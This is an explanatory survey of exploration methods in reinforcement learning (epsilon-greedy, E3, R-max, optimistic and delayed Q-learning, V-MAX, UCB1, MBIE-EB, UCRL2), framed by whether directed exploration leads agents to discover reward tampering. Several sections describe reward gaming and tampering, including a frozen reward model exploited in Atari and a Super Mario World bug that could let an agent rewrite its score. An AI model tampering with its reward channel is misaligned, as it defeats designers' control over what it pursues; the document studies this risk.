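# Optimism and exploration bonuses in reinforcement learning, and whether they lead agents to interfere with their own reward

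## Why a learning agent must try actions it does not yet value

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it a numerical reward. The agent finds out what an action is worth only by taking it, so at every step it either uses what it has learned (exploitation) or tries something whose consequences it knows poorly (exploration). The simplest way to explore is to act at random now and then. Other methods follow a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty, in which the agent acts as if each unknown quantity had the best value that the evidence still allows. Many of these methods use an exploration bonus, which the agent adds to the reward or value of states or actions that are new or uncertain. Researchers developed them because random exploration can be too slow to be practical. Their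 efficiency also raises a safety question, because an agent that explores thoroughly may discover the process that computes its own reward.

### States, actions and values

The standard model of an agent's environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward for each step. The next state depends only on the current state and action. This assumption still allows a wide range of environments. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) points out that the state for a robot vacuum cleaner may be the position of dirt and obstacles in a house, while for an agent that interacts with the wider world it may be the state of the entire universe. In the second case, the state includes the computer that calculates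 the reward, and the agent's actions can affect that computer.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward by following the policy. When a task has no fixed end, researchers usually discount later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now is worth about 0.35.

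*Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) assigns a Q-value to each state-action pair, meaning one action taken in one state. The Q-value is the expected discounted reward for taking that action once and following the policy afterwards. An agent that had the Q-values of the best possible policy would not need a model of its environment, because it could choose the action with the highest Q-value in its current state.

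Q-learning estimates those numbers from experience. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each state-action pair. After it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it changes a single entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, b) ]

The maximum is taken over the actions b available in s′, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight new evidence gets relative to old. All other entries stay the same, so a pair that the agent never tries keeps the value the programmer first gave it.

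### How a greedy agent settles on the wrong action

A greedy agent always takes the action that looks best, and it can fail even with only two actions. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives an example with a single state. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average. The agent tries each action once and from then on takes whichever has the higher average reward so far.

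One time in four, action 2 gives no reward on its only trial. Its average is then 0, against 1/2 for action 1, so the agent stops choosing it and gets no new data that could correct the estimate. From then on, the agent earns an average of a quarter of a point less per round than it would with action 2. A bad streak after a good start can also make the agent abandon action 2. Counting these cases, the chance that it settles permanently on the worse action is one in three if it favours action 2 whenever the averages tie, and higher otherwise.

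Foster and Rakhlin attribute the failure to partial feedback. If the agent saw the reward for both actions in every round, its estimate of action 2's average reward would keep getting more accurate whether or not it chose that action, and acting greedily would do no harm.

The usual fix is epsilon-greedy exploration. The agent takes the best-looking action with probability 1 − ε and picks an action at random with probability ε. The random pick can also land on the best-looking action, so with m actions, each of the others has probability ε/m (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000, *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*). With two actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes the worse-looking one on 5 percent of its steps. In the example, it will eventually discover that action 2 gives more reward. But it keeps picking at random even after it has nothing left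 to learn from doing so, and loses an average of 12.5 points every 1,000 rounds, compared with 250 for an agent stuck on action 1.

Trying each action a few times does not guarantee that the agent will learn the correct values. Watkins and Dayan proved that tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for each state-action pair, converges to the correct Q-values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace, and the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still states the theorem with the same condition. Because rewards and transitions are random, any finite number of trials leaves some chance of a misleading average, and Watkins and Dayan remark that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker condition. A greedy agent violates the condition, but epsilon-greedy with a fixed ε satisfies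 it in an ergodic environment, where the agent can always reach every state from every other. Singh and colleagues show that ε may even shrink in proportion to one over the number of visits to a state, so that the agent never quite stops exploring while its behaviour approaches the greedy choice.

The theorem concerns an infinite future, and in practice greedy learners have sometimes done very well. Singh and colleagues list several, including the best backgammon program of its day and an elevator control system. The dice in backgammon probably led the program into unfamiliar positions without any help from its exploration rule.

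### Undirected and directed exploration

Methods that guarantee the agent will eventually try every state-action pair differ enormously in how long they take. The usual distinction between undirected and directed exploration goes back to *Efficient Exploration In Reinforcement Learning* (Thrun, 1992), a technical report from Carnegie Mellon University. Undirected exploration relies on chance and ignores what the agent has already tried. Directed exploration uses a record of experience, such as visit counts or a measure of uncertainty, to steer the agent towards what it knows little about. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) still described this as the general way to classify exploration methods.

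The lecture notes *Efficient Exploration* class both epsilon-greedy and softmax (or Boltzmann) exploration as undirected. In softmax, the probability of an action rises with its estimated value, so the agent seldom picks actions with very low estimates, as it might with a uniform draw. But two actions with the same estimate get the same probability, even if the agent has tried one once and the other ten thousand times. The notes' first example of a directed method counts visits to each state and favours the least visited.

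Thrun and Moller argue that random actions make an agent waste much of its time in regions it has already explored well, while other regions stay poorly explored. How much time it wastes depends on the layout of the environment, and in at least one layout it wastes nearly all of it.

### What chance costs on a chain

In one example, an agent starts at one end of a row of states, and a large reward lies at the other. In each state, one action moves the agent a step along the row and the other returns it to the start, so reaching the far end takes N correct actions in succession. Returning to the start gives a small reward, which the agent has already found, so the greedy action is always to go back.

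An epsilon-greedy agent then advances only when it acts at random and happens to pick the right action. With ε = 0.1, the probability of this is 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05 at each step. For N = 10, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.05^10, or about 1 in 10^13. At a million attempts per second, the agent would need almost four months on average to succeed once, and each additional state would multiply that time by twenty.

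A directed agent records which actions it has tried in each state and walks to the nearest untried one. Moves on this chain have fixed results, so the agent learns the whole chain by trying each action once. At worst, it tries the wrong action first in every state, and each time it goes back to the start, retraces its steps and takes the other action. For N = 10, this takes 65 steps.

| Correct actions needed (N) | Epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.1): chance per attempt | Uniformly random actions: chance per attempt | Agent that seeks untried actions: most steps needed in total |
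|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 32 | 20 |
| 10 | about 1 in 10^13 | 1 in 1,024 | 65 |
| 20 | about 1 in 10^26 | about 1 in a million | 230 |

Epsilon-greedy does far worse here than choosing actions at random. Because the agent has learned about the small reward, it takes the greedy action back to the start on nineteen steps in twenty.

The same construction appears across the theoretical literature. In Foster and Rakhlin's version, called a combination lock, a wrong action leaves the agent with no chance of reward for the rest of the episode, and an agent that picks uniformly between two actions needs on the order of 2^H episodes to open a lock of H steps. Langford, in *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, uses a chain with A actions and S states in which every action but one leads back to the beginning, and states that occasional random exploration can need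 on the order of A^S trials. According to *Success Probability of Exploration* (2016), Whitehead proved in 1991 that Q-learning with epsilon-greedy exploration can need a number of observations exponential in the distance to the goal.

Partial success doesn't help either. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018), which traces the combination lock back at least to Koenig and Simmons, considers a table that starts at zero in an environment where the only reward is at the end of the correct path. Until the agent completes the whole path, every update replaces a zero with a zero, so even nine correct steps out of ten leave the table unchanged.

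Random exploration does not always take exponentially long, however. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons proved that Q-learning becomes tractable on goal-reaching tasks if each action carries a small penalty or the table starts with different values. The penalty works because each trial of an action lowers its entry in the table. Untried actions then look better than tried ones, so the greedy choice takes the agent somewhere new. This is already a form of optimism, built into the agent's starting values.

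Some environments are also easy to explore at random. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (2018) measures this by the covering length, the number of steps an exploration policy needs to visit every state-action pair at least once with probability 1/2. If that number grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, an agent can explore at random, then switch to greedy behaviour, and still learn efficiently. This is true of an open floor where the agent can undo each step, but not of a chain that resets at every error. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) likewise relates how much experience epsilon-greedy needs to a property of the individual problem called the myopic exploration gap. Foster and Rakhlin write that it remains unclear how much deliberate exploration matters in practice, and in which domains.

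### Regret and sample complexity

Researchers compare exploration methods using two measures. The first, regret, is the reward that an agent loses over a period compared with acting optimally throughout. The greedy agent stuck on action 1 fails by this measure because its regret grows in direct proportion to time. A successful learner's regret grows more slowly, so its average regret per round tends to zero. For a single state with A actions and T rounds, Foster and Rakhlin show that epsilon-greedy achieves this if the designer sets ε lower for longer runs, with regret on the order of A^(1/3) · T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor.

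The other measure is the sample complexity of exploration, which Kakade introduced in 2003. *Incremental Model-based Learners With Formal Learning-Time Guarantees* (2012) defines it as the number of time steps on which the value of the agent's current policy, from its current state, falls short of the best possible value by more than a chosen tolerance. (The literature also writes this tolerance as ε, but it is unrelated to the ε of epsilon-greedy.) An algorithm is PAC-MDP, short for "probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes", if with high probability this count stays below a polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/(1 − γ), and the inverses of the tolerance and of the permitted probability of failure. Epsilon-greedy Q-learning is not PAC-MDP, because its count grows exponentially on the chain. *EUBRL* (2025) uses the same definition for a new algorithm.

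*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* (2020) explains that sample complexity and total loss can rank the same agents in opposite order. With a tolerance of 0.1, an agent that falls short by 50 on ten occasions has a sample complexity of 10 and a total loss of 500. Another that falls short by 0.2 on a thousand occasions has a sample complexity of 1,000 and a total loss of 200. A bound on the number of mistakes does not limit how bad each one is, which matters in any environment where a mistake can be permanent.

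Both measures also use the reward as given. They compare the reward the agent received with the reward it could have received, so an agent that found a way to set its own reward would score very well on either.

### The reward channel

Everitt and colleagues therefore separate the observed reward, which is the number that reaches the agent, from the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers had in mind. The observed reward comes through the reward channel, which is the whole process that produces the number and delivers it to the learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues call this the reward process and include in it the program that computes the reward, the sensors or other sources that feed the program, and sometimes a means for the user to update the program.

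Reward hacking means getting reward in unintended ways. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) divides it according to what the agent exploits. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a flaw in the reward function without changing the function. The paper reproduces an experiment with Atari games in which the reward came from a model that researchers had trained on human feedback and then frozen. A new agent, trained from scratch against the frozen model, earned ever more reward while its actual game score collapsed, because the unchanged model assigned high reward to bad play.

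Reward tampering, or reward-channel interference, is behaviour that changes the process producing the reward. An agent may alter the human feedback, the observations that the reward program receives, the program's code, or the memory location that holds the result. Leike and colleagues give the example of *Super Mario World*, a video game with a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through particular sequences of moves. An agent could in theory use this bug to raise its own score. They call existing examples of tampering somewhat contrived and note that it may need a different remedy from reward gaming. A more accurate reward function can cure gaming, whereas tampering calls for stronger protection of the software, the hardware and the feedback.

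Everitt and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning agents will often have an incentive to tamper with their reward, because tampering can raise the reward they observe. But an agent that learns by trial and error can't respond to this incentive until it has some evidence of it. A tabular Q-learner's estimate for the decisive action stays at its starting value until the agent takes that action. The *Super Mario World* exploit also looks like the far end of a chain, since it takes a long, exact sequence of moves with no gain until the last. An epsilon-greedy agent might never complete such a sequence, in which case its inefficiency would accidentally prevent tampering. An agent that seeks out whatever it has not tried could lose that protection. The question is whether, and under what conditions, directed exploration makes an agent more likely than epsilon-greedy exploration does to discover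 that it can alter its own reward signal.

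## E3 and R-max: treating the unknown as the best possible

On the chain, the agent that walked to the nearest untried action needed to try each action only once, because every move had a fixed result. When results are random, one trial can mislead, so the agent needs a rule for how many trials are enough and when to stop exploring. E3 and R-max are two algorithms that provide such rules. Both are proven to act almost optimally after a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the environment.

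### E3: exploit or plan an escape

Kearns and Singh first presented E3 (Explicit Explore or Exploit) in 1998 and gave the full account in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). Earlier guarantees for general MDPs, like the Q-learning theorem of Watkins and Dayan, applied only in the limit of infinite experience. The closest finite result, by Fiechter, assumed that the agent could reset to a starting state at any time. E3 doesn't need resets, but the agent must be able to recognise each state, and the states must be few enough to list.

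The agent starts with what Kearns and Singh call balanced wandering. It takes any action in a state it has never visited, and otherwise takes the action it has tried least often in that state. It records the reward and the next state each time, and once it has tried every action in a state m times, that state counts as known. From then on, the agent treats the average rewards and next-state frequencies it recorded there as accurate.

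The choice between a sure 1/2 and a three-in-four chance of 1 shows why m must be fairly large. With 20 trials instead of one, the chance that the better action looks no better than the sure one falls from 25 percent to about 1.4 percent. In a larger environment the agent also has to plan many steps ahead, and small errors in each state add up. Kearns and Singh work out how many trials of each action the agent needs to predict the return of any T-step plan to within a tolerance ε (unrelated to the ε of epsilon-greedy). The number is on the order of (N·T·G/ε)⁴, multiplied by the variance of the rewards and by the logarithm of 1/δ, where N is the number of states, G is the largest return possible in T steps, and δ is the permitted probability of failure.

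When the agent is in a known state, it builds a model containing the known states and one extra state representing all the others. Any move out of the known states leads to the extra state, which the agent cannot leave. The agent then solves this model twice. For the exploitation plan, known states have their estimated rewards and the extra state has a reward of zero, so the plan can earn reward only in known states. For the escape plan, known states have a reward of zero and the extra state has the maximum reward, which produces the plan most likely to leave the known states within T steps. If the exploitation plan's return is within ε/2 of the best possible in the whole environment, the agent follows that plan. Otherwise it follows the escape plan and resumes balanced wandering when it reaches an unknown state.

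For instance, once the first four states of the chain are known, the escape plan is four correct actions in a row. Kearns and Singh draw the same contrast with epsilon-greedy, which inserts single exploratory actions, whereas E3 carries out a multi-step plan.

### Why one of the two plans must be worthwhile

Suppose the agent plans 20 steps ahead and can earn at most 1 per step, or 20 per run. On average, the best policy in the whole environment would earn 12, and the best plan within known territory earns 10. The extra 2 can only come from runs that leave known territory. Each of those earns at most 20, so the best policy must leave on at least 2/20, or 10 percent, of its runs. The escape plan is the one most likely to leave, so it also leaves at least 10 percent of the time.

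Kearns and Singh call the general version the Explore or Exploit Lemma. If the best plan within the known states falls short of the optimum by more than α, then some plan reaches an unknown state within T steps with probability greater than α/G. The agent can calculate both quantities from its model, so it doesn't have to guess whether exploring is worthwhile.

The rest of the proof bounds the number of steps the agent needs. Each state becomes known after a fixed number of steps of balanced wandering, so all N states are known after at most N times that number. Each escape attempt has at least a fixed chance of adding a step of balanced wandering, which limits how many attempts the agent is likely to need. Multiplying these numbers by the T steps in each attempt gives a total on the order of (N·T·G/ε)⁵ for discounted rewards, ignoring the variance and logarithmic factors. Kearns and Singh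 made no serious effort to reduce this figure, and they describe their bounds as far too large to establish practical relevance.

The agent cannot normally know the best return in an environment it has not explored. Kearns and Singh therefore offer a version that computes the escape plan first and follows it whenever its chance of success exceeds ε/(2G). Otherwise, the lemma guarantees that the exploitation plan is nearly optimal. This version explores every state it can reach in a reasonable time before it exploits anything.

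### R-max: a single optimistic plan

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, wanted an algorithm that would also work in games. An opponent can influence which states the agent reaches, so the agent cannot choose to explore and be sure of learning something. They replaced E3's two plans with one. In an ordinary MDP, R-max works as follows:

1. The agent starts with a model that contains every real state and one fictitious state. Every action in every state leads to the fictitious state and pays the maximum reward, Rmax. Once there, the agent would collect Rmax forever.
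2. The agent computes the best plan in this model and follows it, recording rewards and next states.
3. When it has tried a state-action pair m times, it replaces the optimistic entry for that pair with the observed reward and the observed frequencies of next states. It then computes a new plan.

The agent always takes the action that looks best in its model, and the model treats every unknown state-action pair as the best possible, so the agent explores without ever deciding to. *Learning to Coordinate Efficiently* (2011) notes that exploitation in the model "may turn out to be exploration with respect to the real model".

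The proof that the agent always either explores or earns well resembles the one for E3. Assume first that the model is exact for known pairs. It then differs from the real environment only at unknown pairs, where it assigns the maximum reward, so the predicted return of its best plan is at least the return of the best real policy. On any walk that stays among known pairs, the plan earns exactly the predicted return. The prediction can therefore be too high by at most the probability of reaching an unknown pair times Rmax, if returns are averages per step. With Rmax = 1, an agent with less than a 5 percent chance of reaching an unknown pair during its next plan must already be within 0.05 of the optimum. If the chance is higher, the agent will soon learn something. Brafman and Tennenholtz then allow for small errors in the model of known pairs and conclude that, with probability at least 1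 − δ, R-max comes within 2ε of the optimal average reward in a number of steps polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, the horizon T, 1/ε and 1/δ. They consider the result mainly interesting where the agent can always get back from one state to another, so that no mistake is irreversible.

Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, give a sharper bound for discounted rewards between 0 and 1. With S states and A actions, and apart from logarithmic factors, the sample complexity of R-max for a tolerance ε is at most on the order of

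S² · A / (ε³ · (1 − γ)⁶)

The formula is a product of four quantities. There are S·A pairs to learn. Each pair needs on the order of S/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴) visits, with the factor of S arising because the agent must estimate a probability for each possible next state. A plan that is not yet good enough reaches an unknown pair with probability at least about ε(1 − γ), so the agent needs about 1/(ε(1 − γ)) plans for each such visit. Each plan lasts about 1/(1 − γ) steps, the effective horizon.

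Doubling the number of actions therefore doubles the bound, and doubling the number of states multiplies it by four. Halving the tolerance multiplies it by eight, and doubling the horizon multiplies it by 64. The bound depends only logarithmically on the permitted probability of failure, so requiring more confidence increases it only slightly. This result shows that R-max is PAC-MDP, and researchers still use the algorithm in proofs, as in *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024).

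### R-max on the chain

Each attempt on the chain begins at the start and ends with a wrong action or at the far end. An R-max agent takes each wrong action at most m times, because by then it has learned that the action only leads back to the start. If reaching the far end takes N correct actions, the agent can fail at most m·N times before it succeeds. The chain is deterministic, so m = 1 would be enough, but an agent that does not know this needs a larger m.

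| Correct actions needed (N) | Epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.1): average attempts | R-max, m = 1: most attempts | R-max, m = 100: most attempts | R-max, m = 100: most steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2 million | 6 | 501 | 1,505 |
| 10 | about 10^13 | 11 | 1,001 | 5,510 |
| 20 | about 10^26 | 21 | 2,001 | 21,020 |

These figures assume that the small reward at the start is low enough for the agent to find the long walk worthwhile.

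The proof requires a value of m far higher than 100. For the chain with N = 10, rewards of at most 1, a tolerance of 0.1 and a horizon of only ten steps, Brafman and Tennenholtz's formula gives about 85 billion visits to each state-action pair. R-max would then need up to 850 billion attempts, about a twelfth as many as epsilon-greedy. At N = 20, with the horizon also doubled, R-max would need about 10^14 attempts, compared with about 10^26 for epsilon-greedy. The proof shows how the number of attempts grows, but people who run the algorithm choose a much smaller m by experiment.

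### Optimism without a model

An agent can also be optimistic without a model of its environment. If a greedy Q-learner's initial values are all higher than any return it could get, untried actions look better than tried ones. A small penalty on each action has the same effect.

Even-Dar and Mansour (2001), in *Convergence of Optimistic and Incremental Q-Learning*, calculate how high the starting values must be to survive a run of bad luck. The largest possible discounted return, Vmax, is Rmax/(1 − γ). Each update multiplies the weight of the starting value by one minus the learning rate. With a fixed learning rate of 0.1, for example, the starting value has a weight of 0.9^20, or about 0.12, after 20 updates. A start at about eight times Vmax would keep the entry at or above Vmax for 20 trials, even if every reward were zero. Even-Dar and Mansour set the starting values so that optimism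 lasts until the agent has enough data on an action, and prove that the greedy agent then converges, with high probability, to a nearly optimal policy. Because the goal is only a nearly optimal policy with high probability, the agent can abandon some actions after finitely many trials, which the Q-learning theorem does not allow. The proof does not bound how long convergence takes.

Delayed Q-learning provides such a limit. *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Strehl, Li and colleagues, 2006) introduced it as a form of Q-learning that changes its value estimate for a state-action pair only after m trials of that pair. The agent averages the m results, each consisting of the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and adds a small constant to keep the estimate optimistic. It adopts the new estimate only if this is lower than the old one by at least that constant. Otherwise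 it keeps the old estimate, and if no other estimate changed during the m trials, it stops collecting data on that pair until one does.

Every successful update lowers an entry by at least a fixed amount, and no entry can fall below zero, so the number of updates is finite. Strehl, Li and Littman bound the sample complexity at about S·A/(ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸). This bound grows linearly with the number of states, while the R-max bound grows quadratically, because the agent estimates one value for each state-action pair instead of the probability of every possible next state. Langford notes that no algorithm can improve on the S·A dependence, apart from logarithmic factors.

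However, the bound for delayed Q-learning grows faster than the bound for R-max as the required accuracy and the horizon increase. If one ignores constants and logarithms, then with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 it is lower than the R-max bound only in environments with more than about 1,000 states.

### The assumed maximum, and when exploration stops

All these methods need an upper limit on how good the unknown could be. Kearns and Singh note that no finite-time guarantee is possible without some upper limit on rewards. For R-max, the designer must supply this limit before learning starts, and its value affects what the agent does.

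In the chain with N = 10, suppose the agent has tried everything except the correct action in the tenth state. To try it from the start, the agent must first take nine steps without reward. In its model, it would then receive Rmax on every step forever, so the plan is worth γ⁹ · Rmax/(1 − γ). Staying at the start and collecting a small reward r on every step is worth r/(1 − γ). The agent therefore goes to try the last action only if γ⁹ · Rmax is greater than r. With γ = 0.9, r must be less than about 0.39 · Rmax.

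Let r be 0.2 and the large reward at the end be 1. If the designer sets Rmax to 1, the agent compares 0.39 with 0.2 and completes the chain. If the designer sets Rmax too low, at 0.5, the agent compares 0.19 with 0.2 and stays at the start permanently, one action short of the large reward. If the designer sets Rmax too high, at 10, the agent would explore the whole chain even if the start already gave a reward of 0.9 per step.

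Brafman and Tennenholtz believe that the agent could learn the maximum reward by raising its estimate whenever it receives a reward as large as the current estimate. They add that this needs a more rigorous justification, because an agent whose estimate starts too low may not explore enough to discover the error. *The many faces of optimism* (2008) instead allows an overestimate, by giving its agent a hypothetical best state whose reward may exceed any the environment provides.

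The same comparison determines when R-max stops exploring. Once known behaviour earns at least as much as the agent could gain from the unknown, discounted for how far away it is, the agent has no reason to try anything new. Strehl, Li and Littman prove a version of this for agents that start with an upper limit on the value of each state-action pair. If the limit for an action in some state is more than ε below the best value achievable from that state, then with high probability the agent will never try that action there.

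Other designs lack this stopping point. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes ZeroRMax, a variant of R-max that sets the reward of every known state to zero. The agent then expects reward only from unknown states, so it keeps exploring however much reward the task gives. Even-Dar and Mansour propose incremental Q-learning, which adds to an action's value each time the agent doesn't choose it. The agent tries every action infinitely often, but spends an ever smaller share of its time on bad ones.

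None of these rules depends on what an untried action does. An R-max agent initially values an action that would alter the reward channel the same as any other. Whether the agent tries it depends on how far away it is, how much reward the task already provides, and what maximum reward the designer chose.

### The cost of ignoring early evidence

Until R-max has tried a state-action pair m times, it ignores what it has observed of that pair, so all unknown actions in a state have the same value. Rao and Whiteson (2012), in *V-MAX*, blame this for the algorithm's poor results in practice. In their example, a single state has two actions, one that always gives a reward of 0 and one that always gives Rmax. With m = 100, an R-max agent may take the zero-reward action 100 times before it revises that action's value.

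V-MAX, their alternative, is optimistic only about the visits still to come. After n of the m visits, the value of a pair is

(n/m) · (estimate from experience) + (1 − n/m) · Vmax

After one trial of the worthless action, the agent can assume at most that the other 99 will give the maximum reward, for an average of 0.99 · Rmax. The good action still has an average of Rmax, so the agent prefers it from then on. Rao and Whiteson prove the same bound on sample complexity for V-MAX as for R-max. The main reason is that V-MAX's value for a state-action pair can only fall as visits accumulate, and it equals the ordinary estimate after m visits, so it is never too low before then.

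They compared the two algorithms and two others on two small tasks, running each algorithm 1,000 times for 25,000 steps at a range of settings. In one task, SixArms, the agent starts in a central state with six actions, each of which may lead to a different state where it can collect rewards. The best of these states is hard to reach. V-MAX earned far more than R-max and matched MBIE, a method whose exploration bonus shrinks with every visit.

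Rao and Whiteson designed the other task, Anchor, to put moderate rewards in the agent's way. In each early state, three of the four actions give an immediate reward, while the fourth gives none but occasionally moves the agent towards a state with a reward of 100 per step. R-max spent long periods in states where it received 40 or 60. V-MAX outperformed R-max and MBIE, and was the only algorithm that consistently reached the maximum reward per step. Once m was large, changing it hardly affected V-MAX's results, whereas MBIE needed careful tuning.

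The fourth algorithm, MoR-MAX, had the best theoretical bound in most respects but the worst results on SixArms. It keeps collecting new batches of m samples for each pair and adopts a batch whenever it leads to a lower value, so an unlucky batch at any time can make the estimated value too low. To guard against this, it needs a larger m, which means more exploration at the start.

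## Confidence bounds: bonuses that shrink with each visit

R-max stays fully optimistic about an action until the m-th trial, whereas a confidence bound adjusts optimism to the data from the first trial. The agent values each action at the highest average reward that is still plausible given its data, and each new trial narrows the range of plausible averages. The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, which has one state and several actions (arms), each giving random rewards with a fixed average.

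### UCB1

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced an algorithm called UCB1, where UCB stands for upper confidence bound. It pulls each arm once and from then on pulls the arm with the highest index:

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of pulls so far, n is the number of pulls of that arm, and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

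The second term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from the true mean. For n independent rewards between 0 and 1, the probability that their average falls short of the true mean by a or more is at most e^(−2na²). UCB1 sets this bound to 1/t⁴. Taking logarithms gives 2na² = 4 ln t, so a = √(2 ln t / n). For an arm with a given number of pulls, the index is therefore below the true mean with probability at most 1/t⁴, which is about 1 in 117 million after 104 total pulls. The bound has to be this small because the proof adds up the chance of error over every possible combination of pull counts for two arms, and over all rounds.

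Suppose arm A has an average of 0.6 after 100 pulls and arm B has an average of 0.4 after 4 pulls. Then t is 104, and the bonuses are about 0.30 for A and 1.52 for B. The indices are about 0.90 and 1.92, so the agent pulls B. If B's average stays at 0.4, the agent pulls it 34 times in a row before its index falls below A's.

When a large bonus leads the agent to pull a poor arm, the mistake corrects itself, because the pull supplies the data the agent lacked and shrinks the bonus. When the agent neglects a good arm after a run of bad luck, that arm's bonus slowly grows, because ln t rises while n stays the same. The greedy agent that got nothing from its first trial of the better action had no such bonus and never tried it again. With the same bad luck, a UCB1 agent returns to the better action on the fifth round.

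The regret bound follows from the same reasoning. Let Δ be the gap between the best arm's mean and a worse arm's mean. The agent can pull the worse arm only if the best arm's average is far too low, the worse arm's average is far too high, or the worse arm's bonus is still more than Δ/2. The first two events are so rare that they account for only a few pulls. The third is impossible once the agent has pulled the worse arm 8 ln t / Δ² times. Auer and colleagues conclude that over T rounds the expected number of pulls of each worse arm is at most 8 ln T / Δ² plus about 4.3. Each such pull adds Δ to the regret, so regret grows only with the logarithm of time. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that no strategy can do better than logarithmic growth in the long run.

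If the arms' true means are 0.6 and 0.4, the UCB1 bound guarantees a regret of at most 369 after 10,000 rounds and 553 after a million. Epsilon-greedy with a fixed ε of 0.1 has a regret of at least 100 after 10,000 rounds and 10,000 after a million. Its regret passes the UCB1 bound at about 43,000 rounds.

With a single state, however, random exploration can also do well. Auer and colleagues proved logarithmic regret for a version of epsilon-greedy in which ε shrinks in proportion to 1/t, if the designer knows a lower bound on the gap between the two best arms. They also compared several methods on seven bandit problems, averaging over 100 runs of 100,000 pulls each. This version of epsilon-greedy was almost always the best when optimally tuned. It did worse when there were many poor arms with very different means, and its performance usually fell quickly when the tuning was off. A variant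 of UCB1 that also uses the variance of the rewards performed about as well in most cases without such tuning. Directed exploration has a large advantage only when the agent must take several correct actions in a row.

### From arms to state-action pairs

In an MDP, the agent can keep a count for each state-action pair and give each pair its own bonus. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, do this in an algorithm called MBIE-EB. The agent records the average reward R̂ and the observed frequencies P̂ of next states, and solves the following equation for all pairs together:

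Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ · Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, b) + β / √n(s, a)

The sum is over next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions b available in s′. In the proof, the constant β is √(ln(2SAm/δ)/2) / (1 − γ), where m is the number of trials after which the agent ignores further data on a pair, and S, A and δ are defined as for R-max.

Strehl and Littman's bound on the sample complexity of MBIE-EB matches the bound for R-max, apart from logarithmic factors. They still expect MBIE-EB to do better in practice, because on a bandit problem a method based on confidence intervals can drop a clearly inferior arm much sooner than R-max does. They also found that the agent performs better with a very large or infinite m, if computing time is not a concern.

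### Why the bonus must pass through the value function

The equation includes the bonus in the calculation of Q, so the value of a state-action pair includes the bonuses of the pairs that the agent can reach afterwards. Otherwise, the agent would respond only to the novelty of the actions available in its current state.

Suppose a one-way corridor ends at a door the agent has never opened. An episode lasts ten steps, and the agent needs nine to reach the door and one to open it. A designer has steered the agent along the corridor 100 times, but never through the door, and the corridor gave no reward. The agent can instead stay at the start and collect 0.1 per step, which it has done 10,000 times. The bonus is 1/√n, and an untried action on the last step has a value of 1, the maximum reward for one step.

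Walking to the door is worth nine bonuses of 0.1 plus 1 for the door, or 1.9 in total. Staying is worth ten rewards of 0.1 plus ten bonuses of 0.01, or 1.1, so the agent sets off for the door. If it added the bonus only when comparing actions in its current state, the first step into the corridor would be worth 0.1 and staying would be worth 1.01. The agent would then stay at the start, although it would open the door immediately if it were placed in front of it.

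### UCRL2: the best of the plausible environments

*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) applies confidence bounds to the whole model. Its UCRL2 algorithm keeps a set of all the MDPs that are plausible given the data so far. After n trials of a state-action pair at time t, the pair's average reward in a plausible MDP may differ from the observed average by up to √(7 ln(2SAt/δ) / 2n). Its next-state probabilities may differ from the observed frequencies by a total of up to √(14 S ln(2At/δ) / n).

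The agent then looks for the plausible MDP and policy that together give the highest average reward. For each state-action pair, it raises the reward as far as the limits allow, then shifts as much probability as it can from the least valuable next states to the most valuable one. It repeats this until the values settle. It follows the resulting policy until the number of trials of some pair has doubled, then plans again.

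UCRL2 needs no resets, so its regret depends on how long the agent takes to recover from a bad move. Jaksch and colleagues measure this by the diameter D, the average number of steps that the quickest policy needs to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after T steps is at most

34 · D · S · √(A · T · ln(T/δ))

They also prove that in some environments every algorithm has an expected regret of at least 0.015 · √(D·S·A·T). The upper bound guarantees nothing if D is infinite, which happens when some mistake is permanent.

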